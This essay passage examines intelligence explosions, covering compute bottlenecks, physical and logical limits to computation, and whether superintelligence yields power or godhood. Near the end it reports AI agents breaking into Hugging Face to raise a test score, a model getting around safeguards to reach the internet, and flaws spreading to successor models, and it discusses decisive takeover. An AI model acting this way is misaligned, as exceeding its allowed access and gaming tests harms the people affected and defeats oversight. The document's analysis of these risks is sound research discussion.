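How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labor and compute initially contribute equally to research, and AI then increases the labor a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, the research effort almost doubles, and no amount of further labor would fully double it. If it is 1, the research effort rises tenfold, and if it is 2, about thirtyfold.

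In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labor can replace compute in AI research, based on how leading AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as relative prices changed. In their estimates, labor can replace compute fairly easily if experiments of a fixed size stay useful, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

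Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster their work would advance with twice the staff or twice the compute.

Limited compute could also reduce the gains from research on algorithms. Many past improvements in algorithms worked much better in large models than in small ones. In an extreme case, capability would equal the amount of training compute multiplied by either that amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 would double capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing without more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they always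 expected to have larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find algorithms that don't depend on larger models.

According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic can still buy more compute each year, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, which is all a software intelligence explosion would have.

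### Easily checked skills and broad ones

Nearly all the strong results above concern tasks with a clear measure of success, such as speeding up code, producing text more cheaply or raising a score. METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern because a computer could check every step. But the models fell short on Epoch's everyday work.

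Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only narrow capability, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while its skill in law, medicine or management rose slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than both kinds accelerating. It might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

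Even the narrow loop could run for only a short time. AI is likely to help most with the parts of model building that take the fewest resources to test, and some of those have little room left for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of what the hardware can deliver can become at most twice as fast. AI would then produce a spurt of growth that lasts until the parts it can't improve become the main limit on progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes far more resources.

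On the other hand, a narrow system could discover something with broad effects. A system used only to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from a few examples and to keep learning while people use them. That would help in almost every field, including those where AI now has too little data to perform well.

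## How far intelligence can go: limits of physics, computation and prediction

Suppose the self-improvement loop does become strong enough to sustain itself. The result would still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, according to Genewein and colleagues, who list six kinds of limit that apply to any intelligent system:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information costs energy |
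| Real time | Nobody can hurry an experiment on the weather, a body or a society |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach, and building the others takes time |
| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems may take more steps than any computer can perform |
| Logic | No method can answer every question about numbers or programs |

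Slow experiments and construction limit what an intelligence can do in the world more than what it can think or know. The other limits bear directly on whether its thought and knowledge could be unlimited.

### What a computation costs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing information has a minimum price. A bit is either 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it was before, turns two possible states into one. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the lost distinction has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. The least possible amount is:

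energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the formula gives about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilization that captured all of it and ran its computers at room temperature would have enough power to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Computers at 30 degrees above absolute zero could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, but they would need far more surface to get rid of their heat. A shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from it to radiate the Sun's whole output at room temperature, and a radius a hundred times larger than that at the colder temperature.

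Landauer's minimum heat applies only to erasing information. Von Neumann had guessed that every logical step must produce heat, and Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why that was wrong. A step that can be undone, such as swapping 0 and 1, loses no information and need not produce any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of such steps, so Landauer's figure does not limit computation itself. But real computers make errors, and removing an error means erasing information, so they always produce some heat.

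### A kilogram of computer

Lloyd asks how much a computer could do if it weighed one kilogram, filled one liter and had nothing but the laws of physics to hold it back. Its speed depends on its energy, because a quantum system with more energy can switch faster from one state to a clearly different one:

maximum operations per second = 2E / πħ

E is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. If the kilogram's entire mass is counted as energy, using Einstein's E = mc², the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, since each one slows down in proportion.

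Hans Bremermann had derived a similar limit in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics found faults in the derivation, including a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The corrected figure is four times as high, a small difference on this scale.

Physics also limits memory, so a machine of finite size and mass can't hold unlimited knowledge, however clever its design. The Bekenstein bound, which Tipler used in his argument about the end of the universe, limits the information in a region in proportion to its radius times its energy. For a sphere of one liter and one kilogram, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate, which treats the contents as very hot radiation, is only about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

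Nobody is likely to build this computer. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Cooling it would be even harder. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would mean shedding about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun emits, from an object the size of a carton of milk. Lloyd infers that the computer would have to run more slowly. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

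The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. Each bit in Lloyd's one-liter machine could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed the machine. A signal would take almost half an hour to cross the room-temperature shell around the Sun. A mind of that size couldn't have quick thoughts that involved all of it. Its parts would have to work alone for long stretches and then compare results, so it would be organized more like a civilization than a single thinker.

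Compressing a one-kilogram computer shortens the delays in sending signals between its bits. The limit is a black hole, in which a signal could travel between any two bits in about the time of one operation. But the black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations, and physicists don't know whether anyone could read the result.

### How many doublings are left

These ceilings are easier to grasp as a number of doublings from today. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 equaled about 16 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it roughly 50 million by now. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 50 million perform about 5 × 10²².

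Each such operation multiplies or adds whole numbers, whereas the physical limits are measured in changes to single bits. The lower figure in each range below assumes a thousand bit changes per chip operation, and the higher figure assumes one.

| Computer | Bit changes per second | Doublings above all of today's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit | 10⁴⁰ | 48–57 |
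| The Sun's output at Landauer's limit, room temperature | 10⁴⁷ | 71–81 |
| 1 kg of matter turned entirely into energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 83–93 |

If AI computing kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the limit set by the Sun's total power output in 41 to 47 years. That pace could hardly last so long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the current power use of AI computing at tens of gigawatts. If it is 30 gigawatts, 53 or 54 of the doublings would have to come from using more power, and most of those would require building in space.

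Today's AI is still far below the physical limits on computation. Our World in Data reports that the largest training run with a published estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. The computers around the Sun could perform at least 10¹⁷ times as many every second.

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling algorithmic efficiency, which has the same effect on a model as doubling compute, adds about 4.5 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, seventy-one doublings of compute would add about 320 points, twenty times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has tested the relationship over anything like that range, and the index may stop being a useful measure long before that point. Better algorithms would add to the gains from extra computing.

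Steady exponential growth could complete seventy or eighty doublings within a human lifetime, and accelerating growth would need less time. Growth could therefore reach the plateau in the curve that Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* early, even if that plateau is many orders of magnitude above the current level.

### The best possible mind

More computing power helps only as far as there is something to gain from it. Is there a best possible way to think? Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, gave a mathematical answer with AIXI, an idealized agent that knows nothing about its world at first and learns by acting in it. It works in four steps:

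1. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, including the rewards that the world hands out.
2. It gives simpler worlds more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a world halves that world's weight, so a 10-bit world starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.
3. It compares the worlds with what it observes, and shifts weight away from those that predict badly.
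4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the worlds, according to their current weights.

AIXI explores without a separate curiosity mechanism. An experiment that is likely to reveal something useful raises the expected reward, so AIXI performs it. AIXI stops exploring once it has learned enough.

Hutter and Shane Legg also proposed a measure of intelligence, the average reward that an agent earns across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. AIXI maximizes this average, so no agent can score higher. Another agent may still do better in a particular world. For example, a program built for chess would beat AIXI the first time AIXI played, before it had learned the rules.

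The case for AIXI as a learner doesn't depend so much on the definition. In a world without randomness whose shortest program is 20 bits long, AIXI can make at most 20 mistakes if it always makes the prediction favored by the greater share of the weight it assigns to possible worlds. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that held at least half of the remaining weight, while the true world, which started with a weight of one in 2²⁰, is never ruled out. If the laws of the world took a million bits to write down, even this ideal learner might make a million mistakes as it learned from the evidence.

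Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can run it. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every sequence that a computer can produce. A second program could then run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program produced it, yet the first program gets every item wrong. So a predictor that can learn every computable sequence can't itself be computable.

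Programs can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing power. Brute-force approximations need an impractical amount of it, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to consider. Genewein and colleagues think that training a large model to predict vast amounts of text may be a more practical approximation, but they call the argument incomplete.

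On this measure, intelligence has a maximum that no real machine can reach, even if each generation improves on the last forever. The maximum's relevance to actual AI is doubtful, because the measure averages over all computable worlds, including countless worlds that nobody will ever live in, and the score depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure simplicity. AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers contain it, and it can't represent itself as part of one. More recent work has extended the theory to agents that are part of their world and share it with others like them.

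### Questions that no program can answer

Alan Turing used the trick of doing the opposite in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the reverse. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a machine could check, leaves some true statements about numbers without a proof.

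These results apply to a superintelligence as much as to any other computer. A self-improving AI therefore can't have a general test that determines whether each possible successor will always behave as intended. It can still prove this for particular successors, especially ones it designs to make the proof easy.

The same goes for individual hard questions. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never stops. Turing's theorem gave no reason to think that this case could or couldn't be settled. Alpöge and Claude settled it in November 2026. Undecidability rules out a method that always works, and therefore rules out knowing everything, but it gives little reason to think that any particular question can't be answered.

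### Problems that take too many steps

Many questions have an answer that a computer could certainly find if it had enough time. Suppose someone must make a series of yes/no choices and has to find the one combination that works. With three choices there are 8 combinations, and every further choice doubles the number. In Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, the limit for all the matter in the universe since it began is about 10¹²⁰ operations. If checking a combination takes one operation, brute force gets this far:

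| Computer | Choices it could search completely |
|---|---|
| All of today's AI chips in one year | 100 |
| The Sun's output at Landauer's limit in one year | 181 |
| All matter since the universe began | 398 |

An airline's schedule involves many thousands of choices, and each one multiplies the number of possible combinations. Faster machines barely help against this kind of growth, so planners need a better method than trying every combination.

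The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve this quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check this quickly. For instance, checking a completed timetable for clashes is easy, but finding one without clashes can be very hard. If P equaled NP, and the method were fast in practice, a machine could find any proof of reasonable length about as easily as it checks one, which would be as close to mathematical omniscience as logic allows.

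Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it as of December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). Scott Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation, now expects a proof before long. Lance Fortnow, another specialist, wrote the same month in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there is still no good approach.

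A close relative of the problem has been solved. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, both are sums of about 10¹⁵⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in under a million steps, but the best general methods known for the permanent take about 10³². Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. This result, known as VP ≠ VNP, means that any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

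A superintelligence can't get around that theorem by being cleverer. It could only change the task, for example by accepting an approximation. Fast methods for approximating the permanent already exist when none of the numbers in the matrix is negative.

Barriers that people assume but haven't proved are much less reliable. Computer scientists had long believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes close to n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes close to n³. Many other results rested on these two assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplifying and strengthening a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. Genewein and colleagues also mention candidate refutations, again by AI, of the Exponential Time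 Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

Both improvements were small. The exponent for the three numbers dropped from 2 to 1.9992, and the one for shortest routes from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change saves about 1% of the steps, before counting overhead. Later work may lower the exponents further, as it did for multiplying tables of numbers, where the exponent has dropped from 3 to below 2.4 since 1969. Forecasts of superintelligence should therefore treat a proved limit as permanent, but an assumed limit as a record of what people have failed to find so far.

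Even a proved limit usually applies to the worst case. Programs routinely solve logic puzzles with millions of variables, because puzzles from real engineering have structure that the programs can exploit. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about complexity limits in general.

### Chaos and the weather

Predicting the future also takes data, and in chaotic systems the amount needed grows rapidly the further ahead one predicts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered this problem around 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation and entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one.

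As a rough guide, suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as accurate would then add a little under a week of useful forecast, and measurements a million times as accurate would add 40 days. An error the width of an atom would grow to a thousand kilometers in 53 doublings, or 106 days. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect knowledge of atoms, so on this model nobody could predict in January whether a storm will hit Florida on a given day in September.

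The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. By the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest swirl we can measure extends the forecast by only about 0.63 times as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving added two days, infinitely many would add 5.4 days in total. Solomonoff's shrinking doublings follow the same arithmetic, but here it limits how far ahead a machine can forecast. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

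AI has nonetheless improved forecasts, because older methods had not reached that limit. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry finds that through early September its errors in storm paths were up to 30% smaller than those of the official five-day forecasts. The model starts from the same kind of measurements as other models but makes better use of them. An extra day of warning gives cities more time to evacuate. But each further day is harder to gain, and beyond a couple of weeks greater intelligence cannot make up for the missing data.

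### Predicting the universe from inside

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos would prevent this prediction only if the intellect's data were imperfect. The physicist David Wolpert found an objection that holds even if the data are perfect.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes predicting, observing and remembering in the same way. Someone sets up a device with a question, and the device answers yes or no. Wolpert counts a device as able to infer a quantity if, for every yes/no question about that quantity's value, some setup guarantees the right answer. The device is itself part of the universe it is asked about.

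The first theorem is that every device faces some question that it can't be sure to answer correctly. Suppose the device must answer by 11 o'clock. The laws of physics carry each state of the universe in which it answers yes forward to some state at noon. The device is asked whether the universe at noon will be *outside* this set of noon states. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

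The result does not depend on chaos or quantum effects, and it holds for devices more powerful than any computer, even if somebody gives them the correct answer in advance. The limit would also remain if Laplace added a second intellect to handle the questions the first can't answer, and an overseer to choose between them. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that all three together form one larger device, which has an unanswerable question of its own.

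A second theorem concerns two devices, such as two scientists called Bob and Alice. Suppose Bob must say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice must say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. In general, no two devices can each reliably infer the other, provided that how one is set up never restricts how the other can be set up. Two rival superintelligences would be in Bob and Alice's position, and at least one could never be certain what the other would conclude.

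Wolpert also shows that a universe can contain at most one device able to infer everything else in it and to emulate every other device. He calls this, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a "monotheism theorem". The same machine a moment later counts as a different device, so it could have this ability at only one moment. It would also need infinitely many possible setups, which the Bekenstein bound rules out for any machine of finite size and energy. Similarly, no device can fully control itself, and no two independent devices can fully control each other.

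These limits are weak in practice, and Wolpert says they are often not relevant. They rule out a guarantee of being right about *everything*, but for any single fact, a device that infers it is logically possible. A machine that failed only on contrived questions about its own answers would still seem all-knowing to most people. But literal omniscience is impossible for any mind inside the universe it tries to know. The simulators in Bostrom's argument would escape this limit for the world they simulate, because they are outside it, but not for the world they live in.

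### The room that remains

The human brain is far from all of these limits. It runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could power some 2 × 10²⁵ brains, or about two quadrillion for every person alive. Its nerve signals travel at about 100 meters a second, a three-millionth of the speed of light, and its size at birth is limited by the width of the birth canal. If AI does level off close to human ability, the reason will have to be a more ordinary one, such as a shortage of data or money, or ideas that become too hard to find.

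Genewein and colleagues stress that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the climate and wildlife of preindustrial times. Physical limits are measured in joules and bits, and computational limits in steps, but nobody knows how many joules, bits or steps a cure for ageing would require.

Bostrom's higher estimate for simulating the entire mental history of humankind was 10³⁶ operations. As a rough comparison, computers that ran at Landauer's limit on the Sun's entire output would perform that many in well under a millionth of a second. As far as energy is concerned, then, a machine could create worlds in Bostrom's sense long before it came close to any physical limit, and it would not need to know everything even about the worlds it created.

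## Whether greater intelligence brings power over the world

A computer that used the Sun's entire output could simulate all of human history in an instant, but building it would take factories, materials and energy, and people own nearly all of these. Today's most capable AI models own nothing and run on machines that their developers can switch off.

Some definitions of intelligence hide the gap between intelligence and power. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many different domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin got so much of what he wanted because millions of people carried out his orders. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem by putting every agent in the same starting position. The relevant question for a superintelligence is how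 much control it could gain, starting as a program in a data center.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom thinks a self-improving AI could gain complete control. In *Superintelligence*, he calls an advantage decisive if it would let its holder dominate the world. Whether one project gets such an advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the takeoff lasts years and the gap is a few months, several projects go through it together, but if the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before anyone else has started.

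The gaps are currently short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. How much such a gap is worth depends on the pace of progress. If two projects follow the same exponential path, one behind the other, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead / doubling time):

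| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | about 4,100 times |

The middle row is close to the recent growth of effective compute, roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, leads of a few months have won companies customers but no control over one another. The bottom row shows how an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. GovAI also warns of this danger, and adds that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict.

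Such an advantage wouldn't last by itself. Once the leader's capability levels off, a rival three months behind on the same path needs three months to catch up, or less if it steals the leader's model. Before then, the leader has to turn its advantage into something more permanent, such as better weapons or control of the chip supply.

The United States once had a much longer lead, as the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it didn't take over the world. Bostrom argues that human governments hold back for reasons that might not restrain a machine, such as uncertainty about the outcome and trouble coordinating their own people. Another, simpler explanation is that the United States knew how to make the bombs but produced them slowly. In 1948, three years into its monopoly, it still had only about 50.

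### From software to factories

An AI could earn money, break into computers or give its owner better advice than any rival gets at the speed of software, because these kinds of power don't require factories. Chips, robots and weapons take longer to make, so the chip and factory feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe can't run at that speed.

A chip factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues infer that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every 12 months. Other physical production grows far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before.

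| What is growing | Doubling time at recent rates | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| World economy (about 3% a year) | 23 years | 230 years |
| Industrial robots at work | 8 years | 80 years |
| Nvidia's AI chip revenue | 1 year | 10 years |

Robots that built robots could beat these rates, but nobody has yet made a set of robots and factories that can produce a complete copy of itself, so any doubling time for one is a guess. If a copy took a year, ten thousand robots would become ten million in ten years, or in 20 months if a copy took two months.

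Even the faster figure is long compared with the leads AI companies have now. A company 12 months ahead in software would still be building its first automated factory when its rivals' software caught up, unless AI greatly shortened the years it takes to build a chip factory.

The physical route also spreads power more widely. If software alone drives the explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect power to go mainly to the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If better chips are needed too, countries that supply the chip industry, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, also gain some power. If the explosion depends on factories and robots, China and the Gulf states could play a large part because they have strong industry and looser regulation. A single all-powerful machine is therefore most plausible if software alone is enough.

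### Power that people have to grant

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence alone would bring much power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have far more of this power now than 10,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same, because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger institutions. A more intelligent AI, they argue, would gain power only as people connected it to these resources, and people can decide how far to do so. They therefore expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of work to consist of controlling AI.

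They also expect the economic effects to take decades, because a new method must be turned into a product and organizations must then change how they work. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain.

A superintelligence might get around slow institutions through better forecasting or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Extra computation gives a machine a huge advantage in chess, but they argue that a good forecasting team with simple tools already gets nearly everything the data can offer. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that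 evolution on the savanna had no reason to produce perfect forecasters, so the human level is unlikely to be the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability was never just biological and will rise as people's tools, including AI, improve. That reply depends on people being able to trust the tools, which is harder if the best forecaster available is the system they need protection from.

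Their position on self-improvement has shifted. In 2025 they maintained that their argument would still hold if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system, where redesigning its software cannot remove them. By July 2026, Narayanan described the framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In a note that September, Narayanan repeated that "the bottlenecks are external" and pointed to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. But Narayanan also conceded in the note that fully autonomous self-improvement could break the balance of control between people and AI, and argued that regulators should target it.

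This is a substantial concession. Outside limits restrain an AI only while the people who impose them understand what it is doing and can refuse. They also restrain uses that need approval, such as treating hospital patients, much more than criminal uses, for which nobody seeks approval.

### What intelligence can't hurry

Amodei expects far more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet names many of the same obstacles. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much each further gain in intelligence is worth when other things stay scarce, much as an economist might ask what an extra farmhand is worth on a small field. Five things limit the return:

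- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and so does an experiment on them.
- Data may be missing. A brilliant particle physicist still needs results from an accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People have laws, habits and the right to say no.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei thinks that several of these limits will weaken over time. An AI could invent faster experiments, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help to reform the rules. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

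A drug shows where the time goes. Suppose that a new one now takes 12 years from first idea to pharmacy, and that an AI can design the molecule in a day. The figures below are illustrative:

| Part of the work | Now | With a superintelligent designer | What sets the time that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing the molecule | 4 years | 1 day | Very little |
| Planning trials, recruiting patients, analyzing results | 3 years | 6 months | Finding willing patients |
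| Watching how animals and patients respond | 4 years | 3 years | The body |
| Official review | 1 year | 3 months | The regulator |
| Total | 12 years | under 4 years | |

The drug arrives about three times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times more intelligent would save hardly any more time, because three of the remaining years are spent waiting. To find out whether the drug still prevents heart attacks after three years, doctors need people to take it for three years. A simulation of the body might replace the wait, but doctors would need data from real bodies before they had reason to trust it.

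An AI could also make medicine advance much faster by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so better choices could yield several times as many useful drugs from the same number of trials, even though each drug would still take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect drug development to speed up, but less than mathematics or computer science.

The development of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine suggests that greater intelligence alone may not speed up such projects much. The company settled on the design in January 2020, about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. A perfect designer would have saved only those two days. Researchers still couldn't tell whether the vaccine worked until enough of the main trial's 30,000 volunteers had caught the virus. The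 11 months were far quicker than usual, partly because governments paid for production before the results were in and companies overlapped stages usually done in sequence. An AI could have recommended both measures, but people with money and authority would still have had to agree to them.

### Why danger doesn't require omnipotence

An AI that can't speed up a clinical trial can still do great harm. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a security test. Those agents were well below superintelligence.

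Obstacles that slow AI down can make it more dangerous if they slow people's responses more than the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might make that time more productive, but parliaments and courts would still run on their usual schedules.

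A lead over rivals can also do damage long before it amounts to world domination. GovAI warns that such a lead could erode the checks and balances within a single country or company. A government whose AI was far better than anything available to its courts, legislature or press could become very hard to hold to account, even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

Self-improvement also risks spreading a flaw from one system to all its successors. An AI helping to build the next model may write some of its training data, grade its answers and check its code. If the older AI has learned to pursue high scores by any means, it could pass that goal on through each of these jobs, even unintentionally. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested something similar in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original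 model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different origins, so a model that a company trains from scratch might not pick up flaws this way, though it still could through faulty grading.

Inspection strongly affects how far a flaw spreads. Suppose that each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and that every later generation inherits it. After 50 generations, the chance that the latest model is flawed is 64%. If developers have a 50% chance of finding and removing an existing flaw in each generation, that figure stays below 4%. Developers would have less time for inspection if generations followed one another faster, and inspection would be less effective if an AI were clever enough to hide a flaw.

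The same difficulty could hold back a hostile AI. It would have no general test of how every possible successor would behave, so it couldn't be sure of passing on its own goals either. It might refuse to build a successor, as Good foresaw, and improve itself instead.

### Buying time

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei, the CEO, said the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

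Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

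Waiting periods do better. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates for both, assuming that the wait applies throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
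|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These medians come from very wide ranges. But it makes sense that a wait in every round has a larger effect than a longer delay to a single training run, because the repeated wait lengthens the generation time, which is the main limit on runaway growth according to Ord's theorem.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. By Amodei's own estimate of the lead over China, if American companies paused alone, Chinese models would usually catch up within 6 to 12 months.

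## Whether a machine could count as a god

A machine that outgrew every rival and every government would hold more power than anyone in history. Whether that would make it a god depends on what "god" means. The strictest meaning comes from classical theism, the idea of God that Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers worked out in the Middle Ages.

| Attribute of God | Meaning in classical theism | Could a superintelligence have it? |
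|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | Knows every truth | Partly |
| All-powerful | Can do anything that involves no contradiction | Partly |
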